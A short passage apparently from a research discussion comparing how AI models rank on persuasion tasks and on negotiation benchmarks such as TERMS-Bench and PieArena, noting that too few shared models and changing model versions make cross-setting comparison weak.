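A few models appear in more than one setting. Claude Opus 4.6 performed best in the policy chats and also took the largest share of the surplus among the thirteen models in TERMS-Bench, where the opponent was a program that ignored the wording of messages. Grok 4.20 was also tested in both studies and came ninth in TERMS-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 may lead both lists because it is more capable in general, and two or three shared models are too few to show whether the rest of the ranking is similar across settings.

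Even with eight models, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. Each setting would also have to test the same version of each model, because one update to GPT-4o raised its persuasive effect by 3.5 percentage points, but the model kept the same name.

Claude Opus 4.5's rank in PieArena depended heavily on whether the negotiation covered anything besides price, so a model doesn't have a single rank as a negotiator that could be compared with its rank as a persuader.
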